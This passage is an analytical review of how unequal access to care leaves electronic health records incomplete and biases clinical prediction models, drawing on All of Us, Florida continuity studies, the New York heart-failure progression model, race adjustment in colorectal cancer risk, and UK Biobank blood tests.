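| Report depression (age-adjusted) | 20.2% | 36.3% | 33.5% |

About 32,000 people had both problems, so they appear in both of the last two columns. Half of White participants had standard care, compared with 39% of Black and 33% of Hispanic participants.

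These groups reflect difficulty getting care, which is different from having few visits. Women see clinicians more often than men, yet they make up a larger share of the people who delayed care. Someone who feels well and hasn't seen a doctor in ten years hasn't delayed care, so they would probably count as having standard care.

After adjustment for age, people with access problems reported more illness for 14 of the 15 most common conditions. Poor access can make people ill, but illness also causes access problems, because people who need more care have more bills to pay and appointments to put off. The exception was breast cancer, which was reported by 4.4% of people with standard care and by 3.7% and 3.9% of people in the other two groups. People who put off care may have fewer mammograms, which would leave more of their cancers undiagnosed and therefore unreported.

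### Conditions missing from the record

For each of 37 conditions, Zink and colleagues took everyone who said they had it and calculated the share with no matching diagnosis in the record. For 29 of the conditions, this share was significantly higher among people with access problems than among people with standard care. It was 47% against 41% for high blood pressure, and 64% against 60% for depression. People with access problems were missing 2.0 diagnoses on average, compared with 1.7 for people with standard care.

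The gaps are modest compared with how much was missing for everyone. Even among people with standard care, the record lacked 60% of self-reported depression. All of Us receives records only from participating sites, so a participant's family doctor may keep a full list of diagnoses that never reaches the programme. That would affect people with and without access problems.

A regression that controlled for the condition and for whether the person reported it gave a similar result. People with access problems were about one percentage point less likely to have a diagnosis on record, or two points when the researchers searched only the previous year of the record, as is common in prediction models. Neither this regression nor the comparison of percentages adjusted for age. People with access problems were about ten years younger on average, and younger people may have shorter records, so age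 could account for part of the gap.

### When patients misreport

The method assumes that patients' self-reports are correct. Mojtahedi, Bolourian and colleagues (2026), in *Discordance Between Electronic Health Records and Self-Reported Data*, have since compared self-reports with health records in All of Us, using separate samples of 43,110 people for colorectal cancer and 32,826 for traumatic brain injury. For each condition, the table includes everyone who had it according to at least one source.

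| | Colorectal cancer | Traumatic brain injury |
|---|---|---|
| Reported and recorded | 905 | 784 |
| Recorded but not reported | 309 | 504 |
| Reported but not recorded | 589 | 2,239 |

A quarter of the people whose records showed colorectal cancer did not report it. The researchers also counted codes for very early growths, which some of these people may not have thought of as cancer. About three-quarters of the people who reported a brain injury had no record of one. Many people with a concussion never see a doctor, and some who report a brain injury may never have had one.

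Misreporting also differs between groups. Compared with White participants, participants of other races and ethnicities had 1.56 times the odds of not reporting a colorectal cancer that was in their record, and 2.18 times the odds for a brain injury. This suggests that self-report is a less reliable measure for some groups. Compared with privately insured people, those on Medicaid had 2.28 times the odds of reporting a colorectal cancer that was missing from their record, which supports the idea that poor access leaves records incomplete. *Concordance Between Survey and Electronic Health Record Data*, a similar comparison among participants in a COVID-19 study, found that agreement varied widely between conditions, with no clear pattern in which ones people reported accurately.

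Misreporting could make one group's records look less complete than another's when they aren't. Suppose the records of two groups each contain 60% of real diagnoses. If 5% of the first group's reports are mistaken and 15% of the second group's are, the records will seem to miss 43% of conditions in the first group and 49% in the second. This six-point gap is as large as the one for high blood pressure.

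Self-report can also hide a real gap between groups, because people can only report a disease they know about. Suppose 100 people in each group have high blood pressure, and doctors have diagnosed 90 in the first group and 70 in the second. If the records contain 60% of diagnoses in both groups, comparing them with self-report will show 40% missing in each. But the records will include 54 of the ill people in the first group and only 42 in the second.

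For diabetes and high blood pressure, which often go undiagnosed, the second error is probably larger, so the true gap may be wider than the survey suggests. Mistaken reports may matter more for depression, which people can recognise in themselves without a diagnosis. The blood tests used by Jeong and colleagues avoid both problems because they don't depend on the record or the patient's memory.

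Survey respondents are also a selected group. In *Prevalence of Risk Factors and Established Cardiovascular Disease Among All of Us*, Yang, Admassu and colleagues (2025) found that 45% of participants had completed the programme's health history survey. Of these, 70% were White and 83% had more than 12 years of education, compared with 52% and 67% of the participants with linked records. If people who struggle to get care are also less likely to fill in long questionnaires, the access study missed many of the patients most relevant to it.

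### Predicting new diabetes

Zink and colleagues next trained models to predict which people would have a first diagnosis of type 2 diabetes recorded within two years. They used 52,046 participants who had no such diagnosis when they completed the survey. The inputs came from the previous two years of each person's record and included conditions, test results, vital signs, the numbers of procedures and medications, and age, gender, race and ethnicity. The best model, a logistic regression, had an AUROC of 0.754.

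AUROC did not differ significantly between the access groups, but sensitivity did.

| | Standard care | Cost-constrained care | Delayed care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 23,705 | 22,822 | 18,626 |
| Average age | 58.3 | 49.9 | 45.4 |
| New diagnoses on record (approximate) | 140 | 160 | 130 |
| Sensitivity | 66.4% | 58.2% | 57.0% |

Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 3.6 points lower for people with access problems. Their sensitivity was 9.4 points lower, so their specificity must have been about two points higher. The model therefore gave lower scores to people with access problems, whether or not they were later diagnosed, and flagged fewer of them because it used a single cut-off for everyone.

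Missing diagnoses would produce this pattern, because a person whose high blood pressure isn't on record looks healthier in the data. Age would also produce it, because the people who delayed care were 13 years younger on average than those with standard care. A model that uses age will give younger people lower scores even if their records are perfect. Comparing people of the same age would help separate the two explanations.

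The difference in sensitivity could also be partly due to chance. Only about 0.6% of participants had a new diagnosis, so the 9.4-point gap is about a dozen people. The paper gives a confidence interval of 56.3% to 57.7% for sensitivity in the delayed-care group, but with about 130 cases the uncertainty should be eight or nine points in each direction. By the same calculation, the true gap between the delayed-care and standard-care groups could be from slightly below zero to about 20 points.

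The researchers acknowledge a further problem with the labels. A person who develops diabetes but puts off seeing a doctor for two years is labelled as not having it. If the model gives that person a low score, the error doesn't reduce its measured sensitivity. The gap could therefore be larger among everyone who developed diabetes than among people with a diagnosis.

### Adding what patients say

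Adding self-reported conditions to the model's inputs raised sensitivity in the cost-constrained group from 58.2% to 69.4%, or about 18 more cases detected. Sensitivity and balanced accuracy also rose in the delayed-care group, and the gaps between these groups and people with standard care shrank greatly or disappeared. The gains in AUROC were not statistically significant.

There is another possible explanation for this result, which otherwise looks like strong evidence that incomplete records caused the gap. The survey asked about type 2 diabetes and prediabetes, and the paper describes adding all the self-reported conditions. The study excluded people who had diabetes on record, but apparently not people who said they had it. If the model could use those answers, some of its extra correct predictions may be for people who already knew they had diabetes but whose local hospital hadn't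 recorded it yet. Such people were common among the patients with high results in the New York emergency departments.

Finding these people helps a hospital complete its records, but it is not the same as predicting new disease. Repeating the analysis without anyone who reported diabetes would show how much of the gain remains.

The researchers also added a model input for whether each person had standard care. AUROC did not change, and sensitivity rose slightly for people who had delayed care. A single yes-or-no variable can raise everyone's score in a group, but it can't identify which members have an unrecorded illness. Self-reported conditions provide that information, though few hospitals collect them routinely.

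The study was published in *Nature Health* in 2026 as *Access to care affects electronic health record reliability and AI-driven disease prediction*. The figures here are from the 2024 preprint.

### Care in other health systems

A record can be incomplete even if the patient sees doctors often, because the visits may take place somewhere else. Researchers call the share of a person's care that one record system captures its continuity. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of electronic health records (EHR) data continuity*, measured it by comparing health records from a network in Florida and neighbouring states with insurance claims, which list the visits an insurer paid for at any provider:

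continuity = ½ × (outpatient visits in the record ÷ outpatient visits in claims + hospital stays in the record ÷ hospital stays in claims)

A patient with two of ten outpatient visits and neither of two hospital stays in the record has a continuity of 10%. The researchers classed 20% or more as high, a low threshold, yet three-quarters of the patients with type 2 diabetes fell below it. Continuity is different from utilisation, since someone with only one outpatient visit and one hospital stay, both in the network, scores 100%.

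The researchers trained models to distinguish patients with type 2 diabetes from patients without it who were matched on age, sex and continuity. The table shows AUROC when they defined diabetes by diagnosis codes alone.

| Training data | Tested on high-continuity patients | Tested on low-continuity patients |
|---|---|---|
| High-continuity patients | 0.901 | 0.569 |
| Low-continuity patients | 0.600 | 0.795 |
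| All patients | 0.860 | 0.788 |

A model trained on fairly complete records performed very well on them but barely better than chance on patchy ones. It had probably learned to treat a missing code as a sign of health, which is much less reliable in a patchy record. A model trained on patchy records also did badly on complete ones. Training on everyone lowered AUROC by about 0.04 for high-continuity patients and less than 0.01 for low-continuity patients, which seems a small loss for a model that works on both.

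Among patients with diabetes, continuity was high for 39% of Hispanic patients, 35% of Black patients and 20% of White patients, contrary to the usual expectation that minority groups have the least complete records. Medicaid explains part of this, since its members had far higher continuity than people on Medicare, but the order was the same among people on Medicaid. Patients with few choices of provider may keep going back to the same one. In this network, keeping only complete records would overrepresent Black and Hispanic patients. The paper is a draft with blanks where the study dates should be, so its exact figures are somewhat uncertain.

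Lee, Tang and colleagues (2026), a team that included three of the same researchers, followed up in *Develop and validate a fair machine learning model to identify patients* by studying how complete a record must be to be usable. They checked 30 chronic conditions and 12 common medicines against linked records and claims, and found that a record capturing about 30% of a person's encounters agreed acceptably with the fuller data on all 42.

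Most hospitals don't have claims to compare against, so Lee and colleagues also trained a model to recognise high-continuity patients from the health record alone. It had an AUROC of 0.77 but was initially biased against Hispanic patients. The researchers were most concerned about wrongly classing complete records as incomplete, because studies that used the model to choose their sample would then needlessly exclude those patients. A correction greatly reduced the bias, and the model also worked on 14,567 commercially insured patients in Louisiana.

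Requiring a minimum number of visits is a cruder way to get fuller records, and it can change a study's result. In *Investigating Primary Care Indications*, a dementia study, the hazard ratio was 0.87 among the three-quarters of patients with the most visits and 0.77 among the quarter with the most.

### Missing problem lists

If incomplete records cause a gap between groups, filling them in should reduce it. Teeple, Smith and colleagues tested this in *Exploring the impact of missingness on racial disparities in predictive performance* (2023), using a model that helps emergency staff at Johns Hopkins Hospital decide who needs care first. The model uses age, sex, vital signs, the patient's main complaint, how they arrived and their problem list, where clinicians track a patient's conditions. It predicts hospital admission, an emergency procedure, and death or direct admission to intensive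 care.

The researchers used 61,782 visits by Black and non-Hispanic White patients. They tested the model with the problem list on arrival, then with the list at the end of the visit or hospital stay, when clinicians had added conditions. The table shows how the model's results for predicting admission changed.

| | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Visits with an empty problem list | 35.6% → 24.1% | 36.3% → 20.3% |
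| AUROC | 0.773 → 0.830 | 0.741 → 0.799 |
| Sensitivity | 58.3% → 72.7% | 61.5% → 77.4% |
| False positive rate | 19.9% → 22.6% | 26.4% → 31.6% |

Fuller problem lists improved the model's ranking of patients by almost the same amount in both groups. Sensitivity also rose in both, with no clear difference between them, but the false positive rate rose more for White patients. The experiment therefore gives little support to the idea that missing problem lists caused a racial gap in this model.

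The experiment could have missed such an effect because clinicians can add conditions only for patients they see. Black patients were more likely to leave without being seen (15.1% against 12.6%) and more likely to go home from the emergency department instead of being admitted. Their lists may have been equally incomplete on arrival, but clinicians may have added fewer conditions afterwards. The experiment would then understate the effect of completing their lists.

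The overall improvement may also be overestimated. Admitted patients spend longer in hospital, so clinicians have more time to add to their problem lists, and a long final list is partly a result of the admission the model is trying to predict. Teeple and colleagues acknowledge that some conditions arose after arrival. They found the same pattern when they kept sepsis and acute kidney injury as recorded on arrival, but that doesn't account for older conditions that staff recorded only because the patient stayed.

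### Should the model know a patient's race?

If a piece of information is less reliable for one racial group, a model without race as an input has to give it the same weight for everyone. Family history of disease is an example. *Association of Disparities in Family History and Family Cancer History* (Chavez-Yenter, Goodman and colleagues, 2022) examined the records of 522,105 primary care patients in Utah and New York. In the Utah system, 71% of White patients and 54% of Black patients had any family history on record. In New York the figures were 70% and 64%, but only 52% for patients who preferred to speak Spanish. Models usually can't distinguish a missing family history from a family with no history of disease.

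Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, tested whether race adjustment, which means giving a model the patient's race, can help. They used 77,836 adults aged 40 to 74 from the Southern Community Cohort Study, which recruited mostly at community health centres in the south-eastern United States. About 69% were Black. Black participants were less likely than White participants to report a family history of colorectal cancer (5.9% against 8.4%) and more likely to say they didn't know (7.2% against 4.4%), although they were slightly more likely to develop colorectal cancer over the next ten years.

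Among White participants, a known family history raised the odds of colorectal cancer (odds ratio 1.74, 95% confidence interval 1.25 to 2.38). Among Black participants it made no difference (0.98, 0.72 to 1.29). The researchers then compared a race-blind risk model with one that included race:

log odds of cancer = b₀ + b₁ × family history + b₂ × Black + b₃ × (family history × Black) + other risk factors

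The last race term, b₃, lets the effect of family history differ between the two groups. The table shows each model's odds of cancer for four kinds of patient, relative to a White patient with no known family history and the same other risk factors.

| | Race-blind model | Race-adjusted model |
|---|---|---|
| White, no known family history | 1 | 1 |
| White, family history | 1.26 | 1.80 |
| Black, no known family history | 1 | 1.38 |
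| Black, family history | 1.26 | 1.40 |

The race-blind model underestimated risk for Black participants and overestimated it for White participants, and the adjusted model was better calibrated for both. Adjustment hardly changed how well the model ranked participants by risk, with AUROC rising from 0.608 to 0.611 among Black participants and from 0.612 to 0.613 among White participants. It had a larger effect on who would be offered screening. Among the half of participants with the highest predicted risk, the proportion who were Black was 66.1% under the race-blind model and 74.4% under the adjusted one.

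Zink and colleagues attribute the difference in family history largely to under-reporting by Black participants, but under-reporting alone can't easily account for it. Suppose 10 in 100 people have a family history that doubles their risk from 1.5% to 3%, and half of them don't report it. Counting those five among the 90 people with no family history raises that group's average risk only to about 1.6%, so people who report a family history still have 1.9 times the risk of those who don't. To remove the association, most of the reported family histories would have to be wrong, or family history would have to matter less for other reasons. Zink and colleagues recognise that other kinds of misreporting could contribute, and found that the result held when they coded family history differently and when they controlled for education, income and insurance.

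Much of the benefit for Black participants came from the higher baseline (1.38 in the table), which the researchers suggest reflects screening, access to care and environment as well as gaps in family history. Race adjustment helped here because it captured a real difference in cancer rates, whatever caused it.

The argument against race adjustment is that race is often a poor stand-in for such causes. Zink and colleagues note that some adjustments rest on dubious data or racially biased beliefs, and that people have mistaken differences produced by social conditions for biological ones. Adjustments can also harm patients directly, for example by moving Black patients into a lower risk category and so reducing their access to screening. Measuring the cause itself avoids some of these problems. A field that distinguishes "no family history" from "nobody asked" would give a model more information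 than the patient's race does, but only if clinicians filled it in.

The researchers also warn that race adjustment may not help if the model predicts a biased label. In the earlier example of two equally ill groups, a model that knows the group will learn that people with two visits have half the risk of people with six. Adjustment can correct for poor inputs, but when the labels are poor, it lets the model reproduce their error more directly.

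The colorectal study was fairly well protected against this. Its cancer cases came from state cancer registries, death records and follow-up surveys, and few people have colorectal cancer for ten years undiagnosed. Its risk factors came from a survey at enrolment, so they reflected what participants knew and were willing to say, not how often they saw a doctor. The study therefore doesn't show that race adjustment would work for a model trained on health records, where visits affect both the inputs and the labels.

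The Florida diabetes models show how hard it is to judge race adjustment in that setting. Huang and colleagues report that removing race and ethnicity from one model lowered its AUROC from 0.838 to 0.698. But its labels were recorded diagnoses, so we can't tell from the drop whether race helped the model find diabetes or predict who would be diagnosed. The version trained on all patients, with diabetes defined by codes alone, flagged 19% of Black and 17% of Hispanic patients without a diagnosis, compared with 7% of White patients. Some of these patients, counted as false positives, may have had undiagnosed diabetes.

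## Heart failure in New York: modelling visits and severity together

Infrequent visits also make it hard to tell how ill a diagnosed patient is. Someone with two visits a year may have mild disease, or severe disease and poor access to care.

*Learning Disease Progression Models That Capture Health Disparities* (Chiang, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem for heart failure, a progressive condition in which the heart can't pump as much blood as the body needs. It uses one model to estimate both how ill each patient is and how often patients come in, so that each estimate helps to interpret the other. This is a disease progression model, which describes how an illness develops in people who have it and doesn't predict who has it. But the delays it measures also affect diagnosis models, because someone who reaches a clinic three years late is labelled as healthy for those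 three years.

### Three equations

The first equation describes a patient's severity, which nobody observes directly:

Z_t = Z_0 + R × t

Z_0 is the severity when the patient first receives care, R is the rate at which it changes, and t is the time since care began. Z here is severity on a scale, whereas in the earlier causal graph it was the presence or absence of disease.

The second equation links severity to X_t, the measurements from a visit at time t:

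X_t = F × Z_t + b + noise

One such measurement is BNP, a hormone the heart releases under strain. Each type of measurement has its own F, the amount it changes per unit of severity, and its own b, its typical value at zero severity. The noise covers everything else that makes equally ill patients' results differ.

The third equation gives the rate at which a patient makes visits:

log(visit rate at time t) = β0 + βZ × Z_t + βA

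Chiang and colleagues treat visits as a Poisson process, in which events happen at random around an average rate. Once the severity is known, one visit doesn't make another more or less likely. β0 sets the rate at a severity of zero, βZ is the effect of severity on the rate, and βA is the difference between a group and the comparison group at the same severity. If patients in the comparison group make two visits a year at severity 0 and βZ is 0.5, the rate is 3.3 visits a year at severity 1 and 5.4 at severity 2. In a group whose βA is −0.1, all three rates are about 10% lower, at 1.8, 3.0 and 4.9.

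Because of the third equation, the dates of visits count as data along with the test results. A long gap is evidence of mild disease, and several visits close together are evidence of severe disease. The straight line in the first equation makes this easy to calculate. Over T years, a patient's expected number of visits is

exp(β0 + βA + βZ × Z_0) × (exp(βZ × R × T) − 1) ÷ (βZ × R)

If the patient in the example starts at severity 0 and worsens by 0.2 a year, they would make about 13 visits in five years, compared with 10 if the disease did not progress.

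The equations allow for three disparities between groups. One group may start care only when its disease is more severe, which gives its members a higher average Z_0. Its members may get worse faster even while receiving care, which gives them a higher average R. Or they may come back less often than equally ill people in other groups, which makes βA negative. A count of encounters mixes all three, since someone can have few visits because of a late start, a mild illness or difficulty getting appointments.

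### Fixing the scale

Severity has no natural unit. If we replaced every severity Z with 2Z + 1, we could halve F and βZ, adjust b and β0 to match, and get the same predicted test results and visit rates. No amount of data could show which version was correct, which means the parameters are not identifiable.

Chiang and colleagues solve this by fixing the distribution of severity in one group, for example with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 at the start of care. Severity in the other groups is then measured relative to that group. βA also needs a reference point, because adding the same amount to every group's βA and subtracting it from β0 would change nothing.

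Fixing one group is enough only because F and b are the same for everybody. If each group had its own b, raising all of one group's severities by 0.5 would not change the predictions, provided its b and βA changed to compensate. Late entry into care and infrequent visits would then explain the same records equally well. The comparison between groups therefore assumes that a given test result indicates the same severity in every group.

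### Why fewer visits look like milder disease

Chiang and colleagues prove that if one group visits less often than another at the same severity, a model that ignores this will underestimate the first group's severity.

Suppose, for simplicity, that heart failure is either mild or severe, and that each kind makes up half the cases in each of two groups. In the well-served group, mild cases average two visits a year and severe cases average six. In the underserved group, mild cases average one visit and severe cases average three. One patient from each group has made three visits this year.

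Three visits is low for a severe case in the well-served group, so the well-served patient has a 33% chance of having severe disease. It is the average for a severe case in the underserved group, so the underserved patient has a 79% chance. A model that ignores the difference between the groups would use their combined averages of 1.5 visits for mild cases and 4.5 for severe ones. It would give both patients a 57% chance, which is too low for the underserved patient and too high for the well-served one.

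The theorem assumes monotonicity, meaning that the visit rate always rises with severity. This is plausible for most people with heart failure, but it can fail among the very ill, some of whom stop travelling to appointments or move to a nursing home where another doctor sees them. If enough patients did this, a low visit count would no longer indicate mild disease, and the error could go in either direction.

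Ignoring the other two disparities also biases the estimates. Because test results are noisy, a model of this kind pulls each patient's estimate towards the average. If it uses one average for everybody, it underestimates severity in a group that enters care late and the rate of progression in a group that gets worse faster.

### Simulated patients

Chiang and colleagues tested the theory on simulated patients, whose true severity they knew. The table shows the average error in estimated severity. Negative numbers mean the model underestimated severity.

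| | Underserved group | Other group |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring differences in visit frequency | −0.37 | +0.33 |
| Full model | −0.02 | +0.01 |

The two errors in the first row add up, so a comparison of the groups would be wrong by 0.70. If the initial severities in the reference group have a standard deviation of 1, that is an error of 0.70 standard deviations, enough to hide a real difference or reverse a small one.

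The simulated patients followed the model's own equations, so the second row shows that the method works when its assumptions are correct. It doesn't show how well the method works for patients whose disease comes and goes, or who have six appointments in the month after a hospital stay and none for the rest of the year.

### 2,942 patients

Chiang and colleagues then applied the model to the records of 2,942 people with heart failure in the NewYork-Presbyterian health system from 2012 to 2020. They found groups facing each of the three disparities. Black patients visited 10% less often than White patients at the same severity. They also entered care later in the disease, by the equivalent of about 3.0 years of progression. For Asian patients the delay was about 3.8 years.

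The 10% is the easier figure to interpret because it is the effect of βA (about −0.105) on the visit rate. It is also small compared with some of the gaps in earlier sections. In the earlier example with a 20% chance of detection per visit, going from 6 visits to 5.4 lowers the chance of a recorded diagnosis from 74% to 70%. If the New York result is typical, late entry probably damages the labels of a heart failure diagnosis model more than infrequent follow-up does.

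The delays in years need more careful interpretation because the model measures severity on a scale without units, and converting a gap to years means dividing it by a rate of progression. A gap of 0.3 is three years if severity rises by 0.1 a year, but one year if it rises by 0.3. The records show progression only after patients have started care, and treatment slows heart failure. If untreated disease gets worse faster, the real delay would be shorter than 3.0 years. The conclusion that Black and Asian patients arrived sicker doesn't depend on this conversion.

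Patients who reach a hospital later in the disease aren't necessarily older. One person might develop heart failure at 45 and reach a hospital at 52 with advanced illness, while another develops it at 64 and comes in at 66. Northwestern University's *Black adults face heart failure nearly 14 years earlier than white patients* (2025) describes a study that compared the age at first admission for heart failure among more than 42,000 patients at 713 American hospitals. Insurance and the economic and educational opportunities in patients' areas explained much of the gap between Black and white patients.

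Age matters for the 10% gap in visits as well, because the visit equation has no term for age. Younger adults generally see doctors less, so if Black patients in New York were also younger than White patients, age could explain some of the gap. That would still be a difference in care at the same severity, but a hospital would need to respond to it differently.

### Who counts as high-risk

Accounting for the disparities meaningfully changed which patients the model classed as high-risk. According to the theory, a model that ignores late entry and infrequent visits underestimates severity in the groups that face them, so correcting for those disparities should move some patients from these groups up the ranking and others down.

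Part of this change comes from the patient's group rather than their own record. Suppose two patients have identical test results that alone point to a severity of 1.0, and the model gives equal weight to the results and to the average for the patient's group. If that average is 0 for one patient's group and 0.4 for the other's, the model will estimate their severities as 0.5 and 0.7. A model that used one average of 0.2 for everybody would estimate 0.6 for both.

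This is a form of race adjustment, and the arguments about family history and colorectal cancer apply here too. It can improve accuracy, because if one group arrives later in the disease, its patients are sicker on average than other patients with the same noisy results. But it would also overestimate severity for a Black patient who came in at the first sign of breathlessness, because other Black patients came late. Overestimation is probably less harmful than underestimation if a high score leads to an extra appointment. It is harder to defend if the score decides who gets an invasive treatment.

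The high-risk list changes, which shows that the assumptions matter, but Chiang and colleagues have no direct measure of severity to show whether the new list is better. Testing that would require comparing the list with an outcome that doesn't depend on visits, such as death. Even that comparison would be imperfect, because a group that receives less care may have a higher death rate at the same initial severity.

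### Care in other places

The model treats a patient's first visit as the start of care, which may be wrong at a large hospital. A patient whose local cardiologist managed their heart failure for three years before referring them to NewYork-Presbyterian would appear to have gone three years without care. If Black and Asian patients were more likely to be referred this way, the model would overstate their delay in getting care.

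Marsolo, Kiernan and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing the impact of privacy-preserving record linkage on record overlap*, measured how much a single record system can miss by linking health records to insurance claims for patients in an American research network. Every clinical characteristic they studied, including heart failure, was between 63% and 173% more common in the linked data than in the health records alone. At least 39 of every 100 people with a given characteristic in the linked data would therefore have had no sign of it in their health record. The difference is too large to ignore, although some of it will be due to false codes in the claims, and the data covered only two years.

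Care elsewhere would also distort the visit rate. If a quarter of one group's appointments were at other hospitals, βA would make that group appear to visit 25% less often at the same severity. This could explain the 10% gap only if Black patients get more of their care elsewhere than White patients do. *Investigation into EHR data coverage in the All of Us Research Program* (Yang, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) compared health records with insurance claims for 246,128 participants. It found that 59.4% of recorded activity fell in months when only one of the two sources showed any. Race made little difference to which source held more, which is mildly reassuring about the comparison between Black and White patients. Hispanic participants, people on lower incomes and people on Medicaid had relatively more of their care in the claims. A study like the New York one could therefore mistake care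 elsewhere for infrequent care in these groups.

Even a single organisation may record its visits in more than one system. According to *A method to enable clinical and translational research teams*, the hospital and the outpatient practices of its affiliated medical college, Weill Cornell Medicine, used separate record systems with shared patient numbers until 2020. A complete count of visits for 2012 to 2020 therefore required combining the two.

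All the New York results come from this one health system. Chiang, Beecy and colleagues presented an early version of the model at a 2024 workshop, in *Bayesian Disease Progression Modeling That Captures And Accounts For Health Disparities*. Chiang, Shanmugam and colleagues (2025) published the full paper under a new title at a conference, where it won the best paper award. Chiang's May 2026 CV (Chiang, 2026) lists no later paper that applies the model to another hospital or disease.

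### Visits without measurements

The three equations describe when patients visit and what their results are, but not whether a clinician orders a test. The joint model in *Joint Modeling of Longitudinal EHR Data with Shared Random Effects* also includes testing, and links it to visits and results through a hidden number, U, for each person. U represents factors such as frailty or attitudes to health. Unlike severity in the New York model, U doesn't change over time.

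In that paper's simulations, correcting for visits alone was sometimes worse than correcting for nothing. In one simulation, the true effect of a characteristic on a test result was −0.50. An ordinary model that ignored both visits and testing gave an average estimate of −0.31, while three methods that corrected only for visits gave about 0.01. These methods assumed that every visit produced a measurement, so they attributed distortions from testing to visits. The joint model's estimate was −0.50. Nearly all methods were accurate when testing depended only on recorded characteristics and visits followed a fairly simple pattern.

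The New York model was not among those tested, but it could have a similar weakness. Suppose that doctors order BNP tests for most White patients with heart failure, but only for the most breathless Black patients. Recorded BNP would overstate the typical Black patient's severity. The model would therefore exaggerate how late Black patients enter care. It would also exaggerate the gap in visits, because it would predict more visits for patients that ill. Even common tests are absent from most visits. In All of Us, the median participant with at least one glucose result had one from only 9.1% of their outpatient visits.

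The joint model's result on race differs from that in All of Us, where the estimated rate of outpatient visits was 6% to 23% higher for Black than for White participants, depending on which patients and which measure of neighbourhood income or insurance the researchers used. The two results don't necessarily conflict. The All of Us analysis adjusted for whether a person had a chronic disease but not for its severity, so Black participants could have made more visits overall because they were sicker, but still fewer than equally ill White participants. All of Us also covers volunteers with all kinds of conditions, while the New York study was about heart failure. Still, the New York study's 10% figure can't be assumed to apply to other diseases or places.

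More elaborate corrections can also overcorrect. In the joint model, HbA1c falls by 22% for each standard deviation increase in the median income of a person's area, about twice the fall in the uncorrected analysis. That would take someone from an HbA1c of 7.0%, in the diabetes range, to about 5.5%, well below it. This seems too large to be an effect of neighbourhood income, so the hidden variable may be accounting for more variation than it should.

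### Does a test result mean the same thing in every group?

The assumption that F and b are the same for everybody is doubtful for at least one measurement, BNP. Laboratories can measure either BNP or NT-proBNP, a fragment that the body produces along with it, and Chiang and colleagues used the same factor to convert between them for all patients.

NT-proBNP appears to be lower in Black people for reasons other than milder heart failure. *Racial/ethnic differences in circulating natriuretic peptide levels* reports that median levels among participants in a diabetes prevention trial were 34.8 ng/L in White people, 28.0 in Hispanic people, 26.9 in Asian people and 24.8 in Black people. The gap was wider in *Race- and Ethnicity-Related Differences in Heart Failure With Preserved Ejection Fraction*, which studied a different type of heart failure from the New York study. Black patients had a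 median of 460, compared with 1,244 for White patients and 1,123 for Asian patients. Differences in severity or age could explain some of that gap.

The conversion adds to the problem, because BNP doesn't differ between the groups the way NT-proBNP does. In *Differences in natriuretic peptide response in self-identified white and black individuals*, resting BNP was 15 ng/L in White participants and 16 in Black participants, while NT-proBNP was 23 and 16. Dividing everyone's NT-proBNP by 1.25, which lies between the two groups' ratios of NT-proBNP to BNP, would give BNP values of 18 and 13. Black participants would then appear to have less strain on their hearts than White participants, although the two groups' measured BNP was about the same. Most people with heart failure have far higher levels, so the ratios may be different in patients.

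If this happened in New York, the model would have underestimated Black patients' severity whenever it relied on NT-proBNP. Black patients would have entered care even later in the disease than the estimated 3.0 years. The gap in visits would also be larger than 10%, because the model would have compared Black patients with White patients who were less ill. This error runs in the opposite direction from those caused by selective testing and care elsewhere, and the records alone can't show which is larger.

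The model estimates one average severity and one βA for each group, which is also a problem for categories as broad as "Asian". WashU Cardiovascular Division's *Global Health Researchers Find Care Disparities Among Asian Heart Failure Patients* (2026) reports that the quality of heart failure care in American hospitals varies among Asian patients. An average delay of 3.8 years could therefore combine long delays in some communities with almost none in others, and a model that used this average would overestimate severity in the communities with little delay.

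Finally, heart failure seldom progresses steadily. Patients can deteriorate in a few days, recover in hospital and then stay stable for years on the right drugs. The model has to treat a crisis as noise or as part of a steady decline. It would also count each follow-up appointment after the crisis as separate evidence of severe disease, even if the hospital books the same four appointments for everyone it discharges. If one group's patients more often enter the record through an emergency admission, their first results would come from when they were sickest, and the model would place them too far along in the disease. Repeating the analysis without the weeks around hospital stays would show how much of the estimated delay depends on those weeks.

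## UK Biobank: blood tests compared with diagnosis records

The New York study had to estimate severity from tests that doctors had chosen to order, so selective testing could have distorted its results undetected. UK Biobank avoids this problem because its staff took blood from participants when they enrolled, between 2006 and 2010, whether or not a doctor wanted a test. Jeong and colleagues compared the results with the health records of 186,449 participants whose general practice records covered at least the year before enrolment, so that they could see diagnoses from before and after the blood test.

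Young, McGovern and colleagues (2022), in *The impact of population-level HbA1c screening on reducing diabetes diagnostic delay*, point out that UK Biobank did not pass the HbA1c results on to participants or their doctors. Any later diagnosis of diabetes therefore came from ordinary care.

Jeong and colleagues use three terms:

- A **disease-range value** is an enrolment result beyond a diagnostic threshold. For diabetes, the threshold is an HbA1c of 48 mmol/mol, which is the same as 6.5%. For anaemia, it is a haemoglobin below 12 g/dL in women or 13 g/dL in men. For chronic kidney disease, it is an estimated filtration rate below 60 on two separate measures, one using creatinine and one using cystatin C, both substances that build up in the blood when the kidneys filter poorly.
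- A **prior record** is any sign of the diagnosis before enrolment, such as a code, a relevant prescription or the participant's own report.
- **Recognition** is the first diagnosis code or relevant prescription after enrolment.

A blood test value in the disease range needs confirmation and a doctor's judgement before it becomes a diagnosis. A doctor may also know about a condition and never code it, so a missing code does not always mean the condition went unrecognised.

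### What the records missed

| | Diabetes | Kidney disease | Anaemia |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with a disease-range value | 6,663 | 1,967 | 7,600 |
| No prior record | 1,245 (19%) | 628 (32%) | 4,694 (62%) |
| Of those, recognised within five years | 81% | 55% | 31% |

Doctors in Australian general practice missed diabetes mostly because they didn't test for it, but lack of testing explains much less of the missing diagnoses in UK Biobank. General practices in England and Wales retested 85% to 97% of the unrecorded participants after enrolment, depending on the condition. Once a practice had an abnormal result of its own, 81% of people in the diabetes range had a diagnosis on record within a year. Kidney disease and anaemia often stayed unrecorded even after an abnormal result. Only 37% of people in the kidney range and 38% of those in the anaemia range had a diagnosis on record within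 a year. Among people who were still unrecorded when a second abnormal result arrived at least 90 days later, the figures were 36% for kidney disease and 24% for anaemia.

Some of these omissions are probably deliberate, since a doctor may reasonably decide that a haemoglobin just under the threshold needs no diagnosis. Only 23% of people less than 0.5 g/dL below the threshold had a recorded diagnosis within five years. The figure was 54% among people at least 2 g/dL below it, so nearly half of the most anaemic group still had no record.

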